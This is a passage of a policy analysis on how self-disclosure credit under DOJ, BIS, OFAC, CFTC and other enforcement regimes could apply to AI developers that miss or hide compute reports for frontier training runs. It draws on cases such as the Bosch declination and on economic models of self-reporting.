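The Justice Department makes an exception when an employee reports the same misconduct both internally and to prosecutors. Even if prosecutors hear from the employee first, the company can still qualify for a declination if it discloses within 120 days of receiving the internal report. The 2026 policy requires it to disclose sooner if reasonably practicable.

The 120-day rule matters for a hidden training run because the people most likely to expose it are the engineers who worked on it. If one of them complained to the company's compliance office on March 1 and wrote to prosecutors two days later, the company would have until June 29 at the latest to disclose the run and still qualify for credit. Under OFAC's approach, the same letter could leave the company without self-disclosure credit, because a company gets none for a whistleblower's report. The 120-day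 rule gives companies a reason to take internal complaints seriously, but it also lets them wait up to four months to disclose, and keeping the run secret may still be valuable to them during that time.

A company that tells only its regulator generally gets no self-disclosure credit from the Justice Department, though prosecutors may count the disclosure toward cooperation or remediation. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, write that a good-faith disclosure to a regulator may still qualify at the department's discretion. They warn that disclosing to BIS alone may not protect a company from prosecution, especially if the violation was willful. BIS can refer a disclosed violation to prosecutors, so a company could supply the evidence for a criminal case but receive self-disclosure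 credit only in BIS's civil case.

Guidance issued on March 30, 2026, made clear that companies should disclose possible export control and sanctions crimes to the Justice Department's National Security Division. Until then, the division had its own policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures*. The usual reward under that policy was a non-prosecution agreement. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* describes the move to a presumption of declination as materially better for companies.

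An AI developer that accidentally miscounted its computing operations would have little reason to contact prosecutors. One that knowingly reported a false figure would need to approach the regulator and prosecutors at about the same time, probably before its lawyers had worked out exactly what had happened.

### Bosch in both systems

The Bosch case of June 2026 shows how the civil and criminal policies work together. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of the company's German subsidiaries made 109 unlicensed sales, worth $72,369,361, to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Most were of tiny motion and pressure sensors used in phones and cars. Huawei was on the Entity List, a BIS list of foreign parties to which companies need a license to export. The products were made outside the United States, but US law covered them because Bosch or its suppliers had used equipment based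 on certain American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) traces the violations to an email of August 25, 2020, in which a compliance employee in Germany told managers that a new BIS rule did not affect the sensors. The employee had confused it with another rule that depends on how much American content a product contains. The managers relied on this advice for four years. For most of that time, the US team handling American export controls consisted mainly of two people, one of them part-time. An AI developer that adopted the wrong method for counting operations could similarly repeat its mistake every quarter.

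Bosch also had many chances to catch the error. At least five other companies warned it that the rule might apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). When the US compliance team sent detailed questions about production equipment, a senior manager replied that the products were unaffected and the staff were too busy. In 2023 a potential supplier pointed to the $300 million penalty BIS had just imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to Huawei.

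#### The civil penalty

BIS set Bosch's penalty at $36,184,680, half the value of the sales. That is the maximum for a case that is disclosed and not egregious. Crowell & Moring infer that BIS classified the case this way, although the agency did not say so explicitly. BIS gave Bosch credit for stopping the sales at once, disclosing them, cooperating and spending heavily on remediation. If Crowell & Moring are right, either cooperation and remediation earned no reduction beyond the one for disclosure, or the ignored warnings canceled out that further reduction.

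BIS could also have reached the same penalty by treating the case as egregious, setting a base penalty of about $72.4 million for a disclosed violation, and halving it for cooperation and remediation. The final amount alone therefore can't show how much of the reduction Bosch earned by disclosing the violation.

If Bosch had kept quiet and BIS had found the sales, the base penalty under the matrix could have reached $72.4 million in an ordinary case and at least $144.7 million in an egregious one. Under the limits that BIS removed in 2024, the base penalty for 109 ordinary violations could not have exceeded about $13.6 million with disclosure or $27.3 million without it. Bosch disclosed the sales and still paid more than the higher of those limits.

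#### The decision not to prosecute

Bosch disclosed the sales to both the Justice Department and BIS before finishing its own investigation. The corrective steps that helped it avoid prosecution included adding 66 employees to its trade compliance organization, according to a June 15, 2026, letter from the Department of Justice (2026). The department also considered the BIS penalty an adequate civil remedy. It added in its public announcement, *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, that there were no aggravating circumstances.

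The declination required Bosch to give up $11,430,098, its pretax profit from the sales. Summaries of the case mention different credits between this sum and the BIS penalty, but the letter and the order fit together exactly:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| BIS civil penalty | $36,184,680 |
| Less the disgorgement payment that BIS credited | −$3,601,029 |
| **Payable to the Commerce Department** | **$32,583,651** |
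| Justice Department disgorgement | $11,430,098 |
| Less the payment to BIS that the Justice Department credited | −$7,829,069 |
| **Payable under the Justice Department agreement** | **$3,601,029** |
| **Total paid by Bosch** | **$36,184,680** |

The Justice Department counted $7.8 million of the BIS payment toward the disgorgement, and BIS counted the remaining $3.6 million of disgorgement toward its penalty. Bosch's total payment therefore equaled the BIS penalty alone. Without these credits, it would have paid about $47.6 million. An authority that wants companies to disclose to two agencies has to coordinate penalties this way, or companies that do so will pay twice for the same violation.

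The value of the declination is harder to estimate. The relevant crime requires willfulness. The letter records that Bosch did not believe its mistakes had been willful, and the department decided not to investigate further. If Bosch was right, a prosecution would probably have failed anyway, and the declination gave the company little. But it was worth a great deal if the warnings would have persuaded a jury that managers knew the sales were illegal. The department can still reopen the matter if it learns new facts, and the letter does not protect any individual from prosecution.

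Bosch still lost money on the violations. Its $36 million payment was a little over three times its profit from the sales, not counting the salaries of 66 new compliance employees. But the payment was only about 0.04 percent of the company's annual revenue of roughly $90 billion.

### Applied Materials, GVA Capital and Exyte

Measuring the value of disclosure by comparing Bosch with a company that paid much more, such as the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, may be misleading. Applied Materials paid a penalty of about $252 million. This was the statutory maximum, twice the value of the sales at issue, which must therefore have been worth about $126 million. Bosch paid half the value of its sales, so Applied Materials' penalty was four times as large relative to sales.

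Disclosure could account for only part of that difference. In the BIS matrix, a failure to disclose doubles the ceiling on a large sale, and a finding that the case was egregious doubles it again. The full maximum is the ceiling for an egregious case that the company did not disclose, which suggests that Applied Materials received no self-disclosure credit. But BIS could also have reached the maximum by finding strong aggravating factors in a disclosed case. If Applied Materials did not disclose, disclosing the same egregious conduct would have lowered its maximum base penalty to about $126 million. To reach $63 million, it would also have had to persuade BIS that the case was not egregious.

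The case of GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, differs even more from Bosch's. In June 2025, OFAC fined GVA about $216 million for managing an investment on behalf of Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire, when its senior managers knew that he was under sanctions. GVA had not disclosed the violations and failed to hand over all the documents that OFAC had subpoenaed. OFAC considered the case egregious and imposed the maximum penalty. Self-disclosure would have halved the base penalty for the sanctions violations, but the rest of the difference between the two outcomes reflects what GVA did and how it treated the investigators. For compute reporting, the case is a better guide to how an authority might treat a developer that hid a run and then obstructed the inquiry than to how an undisclosed mistake might be penalized.

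Exyte, a German company that designs and builds semiconductor plants, disclosed its export violations and still paid a civil penalty. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the settlement confirms that BIS will fine companies that come forward when a case involves a major policy concern, such as semiconductors, Russia or the Entity List, particularly if the company's compliance program was weak. Frontier AI training would presumably count as such a concern. The firm warns that if the government becomes more aggressive toward companies that disclose, more of them may resolve violations internally without reporting them.

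## Can a company get credit for disclosing what the law already required it to report?

Whether a company can get credit for disclosing something it already had to report depends on how the enforcing authority defines "voluntary." A company that hid a training run from the Commerce Department could probably still get credit for disclosing it under the Justice Department's current policy, but probably not under the policy that US attorneys' offices followed until March 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has recently become stricter on this point and now gives its best terms only to firms that have met their existing reporting duties on time.

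This question hardly arises in most export and sanctions cases, where the violation is a forbidden transaction. Export rules prohibited Bosch's unlicensed sales to Huawei but did not require Bosch to report them to BIS. A developer that hides a covered training run, however, has withheld a report it owed BIS by a fixed date, so much of what it later discloses is the overdue report.

### The duty to file and the duty to confess

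A compute reporting rule has to require a company to tell the authority about a covered run by the deadline. It may also require the company to correct a missing or mistaken report once it discovers the problem. A stricter rule would also require the company to admit the violation and explain it. The rule that BIS proposed in 2024 required companies to file reports but not to explain earlier failures.

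Suppose a developer undercounts the compute used in a training run in the spring and files nothing. In September, an engineer finds that the run was above the threshold. If the company then sends BIS the correct number, it has supplied the information the rule required. It has also revealed a violation, because BIS can tell from the dates that the report is late. But BIS still does not know whether the miscount was honest, when someone first noticed it, or whether the same error affected other runs. A company that volunteers those facts has done more than file late, and an authority could give it credit for the additional disclosure.

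A legal duty to correct errors makes it harder to give credit for disclosure. If the law gave companies 30 days to correct an error after discovering it, a company that came forward on day 20 would only be obeying the law, and one that came forward on day 50 would have broken a second rule. If "voluntary" means free of any legal duty, neither company can earn credit, so a clause meant to produce corrections would remove the reward for making them. Congress could go further and require companies to explain their errors, since American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, although the employees who know the facts do.

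Lawmakers can avoid the problem by defining voluntary disclosure by its timing, roughly as the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does. A company must notify OFAC on its own initiative, before any government agency discovers the violation or at the same time. The company's own duty to report does not by itself disqualify it. A bank that files a suspicious activity report, which the Bank Secrecy Act requires, can still earn credit by disclosing the same transaction to OFAC, provided OFAC has not already learned of the violation.

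However, OFAC does not count a disclosure as self-initiated if another agency ordered or even suggested it, or if it answers a subpoena. If BIS copied this approach and one of its officials called a developer to ask about a missing quarterly notice, the developer could no longer get credit for disclosing the run it had left out.

OFAC also accepts notice of a possible violation without an admission that one occurred, and would rather receive too many such notices than too few. The same approach at BIS would help a developer that was unsure whether to count the compute it used to generate synthetic data. The developer could send BIS its calculation and protect its claim to credit if BIS decided that the run was covered.

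### The Justice Department's condition

Federal prosecutors have used two versions of the condition about preexisting obligations. The first, in the Department of Justice's 2023 *United States Attorneys’ Offices Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, denied credit where a company had a "preexisting obligation to disclose, such as pursuant to regulation, contract," or an earlier settlement with the department. It did not specify to whom the company had to owe the disclosure.

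A quarterly report to Commerce would be a regulatory obligation. The company could have argued that it owed Commerce information about a training run, not a confession of misconduct, but that argument is weak when the misconduct is failing to report the run. The 2023 policy also required a company to disclose misconduct before "the government" knew about it, so a developer that sent BIS its overdue notice first might have been too late to get credit from prosecutors.

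The Department of Justice's 2025 policy for the Criminal Division narrowed the condition. A company now loses credit only if it had an obligation to disclose "the misconduct" to the department itself. The department-wide policy of March 2026 keeps this wording, according to the definition quoted in the National Law Review's *The DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). That policy was still in force in July, when the department updated its page on *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*.

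A report owed to Commerce seems to fall outside the newer condition because Commerce is a different department and the company owes it facts about a training run, not an account of wrongdoing. The first reason matters more, because even if a statute required companies to disclose their reporting failures to Commerce, a disclosure to prosecutors would still be voluntary under this wording. The text favors the company, though prosecutors might resist that reading when concealing the report was the entire offense.

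| Source of the duty | 2023 wording | 2025 and 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A regulation requires quarterly reports to Commerce | Probably no credit | Credit probably available |
| A statute requires companies to admit reporting failures to Commerce | No credit | Credit probably available |
| A contract requires a developer to tell its cloud provider about covered runs | Possibly no credit | Credit available |
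| An earlier settlement requires a company to report new crimes to prosecutors | No credit | No credit |
| A law requires developers to alert the FBI to certain incidents | Probably no credit | Uncertain |

The last row could matter under the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to alert law enforcement to the most dangerous incidents. If a developer had to alert the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, and failed to, prosecutors could argue that it had a preexisting obligation to disclose to the department. The developer would reply that it had to disclose only the incident, not its own misconduct. If it lost that argument, it could still qualify for the near-miss track. Congress could avoid the dispute by sending these alerts to another agency or by stating that they do not affect a company's eligibility for credit.

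The narrower wording has a drawback for companies, though. Just as a duty to report to Commerce does not count as a duty to report to prosecutors, a disclosure made only to Commerce does not normally count as a disclosure to them. Prosecutors can make exceptions, but McCullough, Moss and Moore (2026), in *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*, warn that a company will not get credit if it ignores signs of a crime and makes a limited disclosure to a regulator. A developer would risk losing credit this way if it sent BIS the right figure but left out the email in which a manager had told staff to omit the run.

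### OFAC's schedule for late reports

OFAC depends on both mandatory and voluntary reports, and its guidelines set separate penalties for late reports. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) sets the maximum amounts, which still apply in 2026.

| Failure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Required report filed up to 30 days late | $3,642 |
| Required report filed more than 30 days late | $7,289 |
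| Late report about blocked assets | A further $1,459 for every 30 days, up to five years |
| Failure to answer OFAC's demand for information | $29,150, or $72,876 if the suspected violation involves a transaction above $500,000 |
| Failure to keep required records | $73,011 |

A company that reports blocked assets 180 days late can owe $7,289 plus six increments of $1,459, or $16,043. After five years the maximum is about $95,000.

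OFAC's penalty schedule has no separate discount for self-disclosure. It may not need one, because a company that files late without prompting already faces a much smaller penalty than one that ignores a demand from OFAC. OFAC can impose the penalty for ignoring a demand again each month, so six months of silence about a large transaction could cost $437,256. That is about 27 times the maximum for a blocked-assets report filed 180 days late, although the two penalties cover different duties.

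These sums are trivial for a frontier developer, but an authority could use the same structure with larger amounts. It would suit a company that scheduled a run in March and told BIS in July instead of April, since officials would only have to count the days. It would be a poor way to penalize a hidden run, because the charge for lateness is the same whether the company forgot the report or deliberately withheld it. OFAC applies these amounts only "as a general matter," which leaves it some room to treat concealment differently.

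US banking law distinguishes honest errors from other reporting failures. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *12 USC 3110*, a foreign bank falls into the lowest penalty tier if it has procedures reasonably adapted to avoid errors but still misses a report, or files a false one, by mistake. The same tier covers a report that is inadvertently and only minimally late. A similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) generally charged a bank in the lowest tier $330 a day for the first 15 days and $660 a day after that, so a report 60 days late would have cost $34,650. A developer that logged its operations carefully but still miscounted would fit this tier, even if it had disclosed nothing voluntarily.

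### Swap data errors

The closest existing parallel to a duty to correct a compute report may be the duty to correct reports of swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments based on something like an interest rate. Firms must report their swaps to central databases. The CFTC (2022) warned that the databases still listed many swaps as open after they had ended, and reminded firms of their continuing duty to correct errors.

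From December 5, 2022, a firm that discovered a reporting error it could not correct in time had to notify CFTC staff. A staff letter from the CFTC (2022) supplied a standard form for doing so. This required the firm to tell its regulator about a reporting failure that might be its own fault, which is close to compulsory self-disclosure. The duty may have eased since July 2025, when the CFTC (2025) issued a no-action letter about the notification requirements. In such letters, staff usually promise not to recommend enforcement in certain circumstances.

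#### The 2025 advisory

In a February 2025 advisory, the CFTC (2025) published its first table of discounts for self-reporting and cooperation, which go up to 55 percent. According to a National Law Review article on the advisory, a firm required to list compliance problems in an annual report could still earn credit for reporting one promptly before that report was due. *How Much Do the CFTC Enforcement Related Advisories Change the Calculus* (2025) describes giving credit for reports that regulations already required as a break with earlier guidance.

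The approach makes sense if the agency values speed. A firm that finds a problem ten months before its annual report is due can give the agency ten extra months to act. With quarterly compute reports, the gain would be smaller but still useful. A developer that discovered a miscount on April 20 and disclosed it the next day would give BIS the correct figure 85 days before the July 15 notice.

#### The 2026 policy

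That advisory lasted about 15 months. In May 2026 the CFTC's *New Division of Enforcement Policy on Cooperation* (2026) replaced it and all earlier policies on the subject, as Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Division of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Policy* explains. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, enforcement staff will now recommend no action against a firm that reports voluntarily, cooperates, fixes the problem and repays any losses or gains. According to a summary on LexBlog, a firm may not delay its disclosure until a routine reporting date.

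According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Division of Enforcement Issues New Cooperation Advisory* (2026), the firm must also have met, on time, any separate legal duty to provide related information to the CFTC. A compute reporting rule with the same condition would probably disqualify a developer that hid a run in April and disclosed it in September. The developer could argue that failing to report the run in April was the violation itself, not a breach of a "separate" duty. BIS could respond that the developer also left the run out of its July notice.

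The developer would still get a large discount if BIS copied the rest of the CFTC policy. A firm whose report does not qualify as voluntary can have its penalty cut by 50 to 75 percent if it meets the other conditions, so it would pay between $2.5 million and $5 million on a $10 million penalty. The largest discount under the 2025 advisory would have left it paying $4.5 million. The 2026 policy reserves full leniency for firms that kept up with their filings but still gives the others a strong reason to come forward. For compute reporting, that seems better than denying all credit to any company that missed a deadline.

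Both CFTC policies also protect a firm whose good-faith self-report turns out to be wrong, as long as it corrects the error promptly. A developer that has just found a miscount may need several attempts to get the total right, so a similar protection would let it notify BIS before it finished recounting. The protection would cover errors in the self-report but not the original miscount.

The CFTC's 2026 policy also lets a report to any of the agency's divisions qualify for credit. In an earlier case, Raizen Energia, a firm got no cooperation credit because it had reported to an operating division but not to the enforcement division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The engineers who prepare a developer's compute reports would probably deal with technical staff at BIS, and might well tell those staff about an error first.

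### Overdue chemical studies and product hazards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once offered fixed penalties for reports that were years overdue. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to tell the agency immediately when it obtains information suggesting that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The agency suspected that many companies had relevant studies in their files, and in 1991 it opened the Compliance Audit Program, which let companies sign up, search those files and submit what they found. They paid $15,000 for each overdue study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million per company.

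The statutory maximum penalty at the time was $25,000 a day, so a company could in theory have been fined more than $9 million for submitting a single study one year late. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. The cap on penalties also encouraged them to search thoroughly, because a company with only animal studies reached the cap at its 167th study and could submit the rest without further penalty. The program closed long ago, but the duty to report remains.

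The EPA program is good evidence that a discount can bring in reports that companies already owed. It is weaker evidence for a permanent credit, because companies in the 1980s could not have planned around an offer that did not yet exist. Chemical studies also stay useful much longer than reports on training runs. A 1980 finding that a solvent damages the liver is still useful in 1992 if factories still use the solvent, whereas newer models may replace the model from a reported training run within a year.

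The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is much less forgiving of late reports. A company that learns of a potentially dangerous defect must report it immediately, which the commission interprets as within 24 hours. The maximum penalty, set in 2022, is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. In January 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for its delay in reporting a treadmill that pulled people and objects underneath it. By the time Peloton reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child.

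Companies that report hazards late have often turned themselves in, and their own filings help prove the delay. If the commission halved the penalty whenever a company reported itself, it would halve the penalty in many ordinary late-report cases. A company that had just discovered an overlooked complaint would get the same discount as one that had known about the danger for a year. A compute reporting authority would face the same problem if it gave full credit for any late notice that arrived before an investigation.

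### Paying companies to be late

Giving credit for an overdue report may seem unfair to companies that file on time. A developer that files on April 15 reveals its plans to the government, answers follow-up questions and receives no reward. A rival that hides a similar training run until September can then disclose it and have its penalty halved. Five months of secrecy may have been worth more to the rival than the reduced penalty.

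OFAC defends self-disclosure credit on the ground that it uncovers violations the agency would otherwise miss, but this applies to only some reporting failures. If a company omits a planned run from its April notice but includes it in July, BIS gets the information without having to offer a reduced penalty. A small fixed late fee would be enough in that case.

The case for giving credit is strongest when a company made an honest miscount. The company did not choose the violation, so the prospect of a lower penalty could not have motivated it. If the company expects the full penalty for coming forward, its lawyers may advise it to use the right method next time and say nothing about the old run. The government would then get neither a penalty nor a report.

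When a company has deliberately hidden a run, the value of its confession depends on what BIS would have found without it. If a cloud provider or an unhappy engineer was about to report the run anyway, BIS learns of it only a few weeks sooner. If the developer owns its data center and few people know about the run, BIS may learn something it would never have discovered. Even then, the rule was partly meant to give BIS advance notice, which a company that confesses in September cannot provide for a run that finished in June. The company can still explain how it hid the run, identify who approved the decision and disclose any other hidden runs. Those facts would justify a larger discount than the overdue notice alone.

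## How large must a discount be before a company will report itself?

A company that wants to pay as little as possible will report its own violation only if the discounted penalty is no larger than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The less likely the authority is to find the violation on its own, the larger the discount has to be. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the discount has to be at least 90 percent, so halving the penalty, as BIS and OFAC do, would not be enough.

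### The disclosure condition

Let F be the full penalty, p the detection probability, and r the share of the full penalty that a company still pays after disclosing. Assume that the company already knows of its violation and is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $2 million. Silence then costs it pF on average, and disclosure costs rF for certain. It reports if

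rF ≤ pF

F cancels out, which leaves r ≤ p. A company offered a 50% discount will therefore report itself only if the authority has at least a 50% chance of finding the violation.

Suppose a developer failed to report a covered training run and the full penalty is $20 million:

| Detection probability | Expected cost of silence | Cost of disclosing at half price | Smallest discount that would work |
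|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $10 million | 90% |
| 30% | $6 million | $10 million | 70% |
| 50% | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| 60% | $12 million | $10 million | 40% |

Raising the full penalty doesn't change the last column. With a penalty of $200 million and a 10 percent chance of detection, staying silent would have an expected cost of $20 million, while disclosing with a 50 percent discount would cost $100 million. The larger penalty might deter a company from hiding a run, but it doesn't give a company that has already hidden one any more reason to confess.

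An authority can do more by raising the penalty only for companies that knew of a violation and kept quiet, as BIS has been able to do since 2024. If the penalty for these companies rises to 1.5F, a company reports when 0.5F ≤ 1.5pF, so the detection probability needs to be only one third. At 40 percent, the expected penalty for staying silent would rise from $8 million to $12 million, which is more than the $10 million penalty for disclosing. At 10 percent, it would still be only $3 million. BIS may also be unable to raise the penalty, because its base penalty for an egregious, undisclosed case can already be the statutory maximum.

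Cooperation credit can weaken the incentive to disclose. In this example, OFAC's cut of 25 to 40 percent for a company that cooperates after being caught would lower the penalty to between $12 million and $15 million. Disclosing at $10 million would then pay only if the probability of detection were at least 67 percent with the smaller cut, or 83 percent with the larger one. The threshold returns to 50 percent if a company that discloses also receives the same percentage cut for cooperating.

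*The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen 2012) identifies a related flaw in the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which give the most culpable companies a smaller discount for reporting themselves. Judges multiply a base fine by a figure that depends on the company's "culpability score." Reporting promptly, cooperating and accepting responsibility together take five points off the score. A company with at least 5,000 employees whose senior managers took part in the crime starts with ten points, and a recent history of the same offense raises that to twelve. But the multiplier stops rising at ten, so the first two points of the reduction have no effect. The company still pays 70 percent of the full fine and gains from reporting only if its chance of being caught otherwise is at least 70 percent. A company that starts with five points saves at least 90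 percent of the fine.

Arlen calls this perverse because crimes by managers of large firms are often the hardest to detect. The same problem would arise if executives at a large AI developer agreed to hide a training run. An authority might reasonably impose a higher penalty in that case, but if it also offers a smaller percentage discount, the developer probably won't report the run, and the authority will have to find it.

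### Leniency without weaker deterrence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows when an authority can reward confession without encouraging more violations. In its model, people break a rule if their benefit exceeds the expected penalty, and the authority pays to examine some of them at random. If the penalty for confessing equals the expected penalty for staying silent (r = p), breaking the rule is no more attractive than before. Violators confess, and the authority no longer has to spend money looking for them.

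Suppose that 100 companies are subject to a rule and 30 of them break it. The authority audits one company in five, at $1 million per audit. Its 20 audits catch six violators on average, and it collects $20 million from each, for a total of $120 million. Now suppose it offers to accept $4 million from any company that confesses. All 30 violators confess, and the authority audits a fifth of the remaining 70 companies. It still collects $120 million but performs only 14 audits, which saves $6 million.

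All 14 audited companies are innocent, but the authority can't stop auditing, because without the threat of an audit the violators would have no reason to confess. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of an Environmental Protection Agency program, concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but does not eliminate them. The economist Arun Malik, using a separate model of pollution enforcement published in 1993, also found that self-reporting lets a regulator achieve the same compliance at lower cost. In both models, the regulator may do best to audit silent firms more often than it would without self-reporting, because it no longer audits firms that confess.

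Processing confessions also costs money. According to Kaplow and Shavell, self-reporting may not be worth the trouble for minor violations, because the authority has to handle every confession, including those from people it would never have caught. BIS partly avoids this problem by letting companies report minor export violations in a quarterly list.

In compute reporting, self-disclosure would save BIS few audits. If the rule covered 15 companies, three of them broke it and BIS audited one in five, self-reports from all three would spare the agency less than one audit on average. A better argument for giving credit here is that BIS could act on what companies disclosed.

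*Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) analyzes violations that leave damage to clean up. A polluter that stays silent cleans up only if the authority catches it, so persuading it to report can prevent further harm. For a hidden training run, cleanup might mean securing the model's weights or completing tests that the authority would have asked about. These steps are worth more if the company reports before it releases the model than a year afterward. An authority could therefore justify a larger discount for early disclosure even if its chance of finding the run had not changed.

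Lower penalties can even improve compliance. *Truth or Consequences* (Livernois and McKenna, 1996) extends the usual model of pollution fines by requiring firms to report their emissions and giving the regulator power to enforce the standard. Under plausible conditions, more firms comply when the fine for exceeding the standard is lower. A firm that expects a modest fine has less reason to falsify its report, and if it truthfully reports a violation, the regulator can order it to comply. The analogy with compute reporting is imperfect, because training a very large model would not itself have been illegal under the 2024 proposal.

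#### One discount for many companies

The rule r = p is hard to apply because p differs from one violation to the next. Kaplow and Shavell suggest a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and a small one for someone who waits until the police have a lot. A published discount of 50 percent treats both the same. Companies also usually know better than the authority how likely they are to be caught.

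Suppose half of all hidden runs have a 10 percent chance of being detected and the other half have a 60 percent chance, with a full penalty of $20 million in each case. A 50 percent discount would lead companies to disclose only the runs that the authority would probably have found anyway. To get the others disclosed, the authority would have to offer a 90 percent discount. But then a company with a 60 percent chance of detection could disclose for $2 million instead of facing an expected penalty of $12 million, and it might even plan a violation with that discount in mind.

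### Why a company might prefer not to look

The discussion so far has assumed that the company knows about its violation. Often it will find out only if it checks, and checking can create legal risk on top of the cost of compliance staff. Arlen (1994) pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that a company that looks for wrongdoing also creates evidence against itself.

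*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows how monitoring can raise a firm's expected penalty, using the example of a firm whose employees commit five violations if nobody monitors them. The government detects one in five violations on average, so the firm expects to pay one full penalty, F. If the firm monitors its employees, they commit only three violations, but the probability of detecting each one rises to one half, partly because the government can subpoena the firm's records. The expected penalty is then 1.5F. If F is $20 million, monitoring prevents two violations but adds $10 million to the firm's expected penalty, on top of the cost of the monitoring itself, and raising F would make that increase larger.

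The need for disclosure credit depends on the kind of internal control. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that prevent violations from measures that make violations easier to detect and punish. A developer that checks its operation count before each quarterly deadline is mostly preventing violations, and the ordinary penalty gives it a reason to do so. Recounting last year's runs can only reveal past violations, so a developer is unlikely to do it voluntarily unless it expects credit for what it finds.

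In the same example, suppose monitoring costs $2 million and the authority takes 40 percent off the penalties of firms that monitor. Each penalty would then be $12 million. The firm would expect to pay $18 million in penalties and $2 million for monitoring, the same $20 million it would expect to pay without monitoring. A credit larger than 40 percent would make monitoring worthwhile.

If the authority gives credit only for disclosure, the discount has to be larger. Assume that monitoring uncovers all three violations and the firm can disclose each for $10 million, half the full penalty. Disclosing all three would cost $30 million, the same as the expected penalty for silence, so the firm has no reason to stay silent once it has found them. But it would have expected to pay only $20 million if it had never looked, so a 50 percent discount is too small to make it monitor. For monitoring and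 disclosure together to cost no more than $20 million, the penalty for each disclosed violation has to fall to $6 million, a discount of 70 percent.

The company also has a reason to announce monitoring and not carry it out. If the employees believe the announcement, they commit only three violations, each with a one-in-five chance of detection, and the expected penalty falls to $12 million. Monitoring them would cost $32 million. Employees who understand this may ignore the announcement. Credit for real monitoring makes the announcement more believable, provided the authority can check afterward that the monitoring took place. For compute reporting, automatic logs with reliable dates would make that check fairly easy.

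Arlen and Kraakman recommend high penalties, with large reductions for companies that monitor and report. Those companies would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an unreported run did $2 million of harm and the authority would detect half of such runs, the company would owe $4 million. Without this charge, a company with a good compliance department could profit from violations.

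They are skeptical of barring the government from using a company's own information against it, as Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would do for incident reports. They think companies would not trust officials to ignore that information and laboriously build the same case from outside evidence.

### Where the assumptions fail

A real company has to guess p, and Kaplow and Shavell note that some violators will underestimate the chance of being caught or the size of the penalty. Others don't realize they have broken a rule. An authority could correct some of these mistakes by publishing how it found past violations, though companies might also learn which kinds it tends to miss.

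The discount is also uncertain, because BIS has discretion over the final penalty and may decide that a disclosure came too late. If a company expects a 70 percent chance of paying $10 million after disclosing and a 30 percent chance of paying the full $20 million, disclosure costs $13 million on average. Disclosing is then cheaper on average than staying silent only if the chance of detection is above 65 percent.

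Most people will pay something to avoid risk. A risk-averse company might choose a guaranteed $10 million penalty over a 40 percent chance of a $20 million one, even though the expected cost of taking that chance is only $8 million. But $20 million is a small sum for a frontier developer, so risk aversion probably has little effect unless the company also fears prosecution or a ban on releasing its models.

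#### Liabilities beyond the penalty

A disclosure to BIS may also lead to state lawsuits, lost contracts or a wider investigation. Suppose these consequences would cost the company another $10 million whether it confessed or was caught. With BIS still offering half off, disclosure would cost $20 million for certain, and silence would cost an average of $30 million multiplied by p, the probability of detection. Disclosure would be cheaper only if p were above two thirds. The larger these other costs are, the less a discount from one authority does to encourage disclosure.

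The effect reverses if disclosure removes a liability. Suppose that detection would lead to a criminal conviction costing the company $80 million in fines and lost business, but that the Justice Department would decline to prosecute if the company disclosed. Being caught would then cost $100 million in total, so even with a 10 percent chance of detection, silence would have an expected cost of $10 million, the same as disclosing. For a company that deliberately hid a run, the Justice Department's policy could matter much more than BIS's discount. A company that made an honest miscount has no criminal liability to escape, so it might need a larger civil discount than one that hid a run.

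A regulator can also reward disclosure in its later dealings with the company. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) presents a model in which more lenient future enforcement for firms that police themselves increases auditing, cleanup and disclosure. Future leniency might appeal to developers that have to file every quarter, but in the model it can also lead some firms to replace deliberate compliance with self-policing.

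#### Managers who would lose by disclosing

The model treats the company as one decision-maker, but the people who decide whether to disclose don't pay the fine. The manager who approved a hidden run might lose his job or face charges if the company reported it and gave prosecutors the facts about him, so he may prefer silence even when disclosure would save the company millions of dollars.

Arlen and Kraakman accept that managers of publicly held firms bear much of the burden of compliance but do not directly bear the firm's penalties. They think this makes corporate penalties less effective but doesn't change how an authority should design them, and that the solution may be separate incentives for individuals. In her later article, Arlen adds that shareholders can't easily see whether managers take compliance seriously, so the government may sometimes need to require a compliance program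 or an outside monitor in addition to offering credit.

Angelucci and Han, who also study how employees' incentives differ from their employer's, combine partial credit for the company with leniency for employees who report. A compute authority could similarly promise not to pursue an engineer who revealed a run she had helped hide. Her manager would then worry that she might report it, and disclosing first would look safer.

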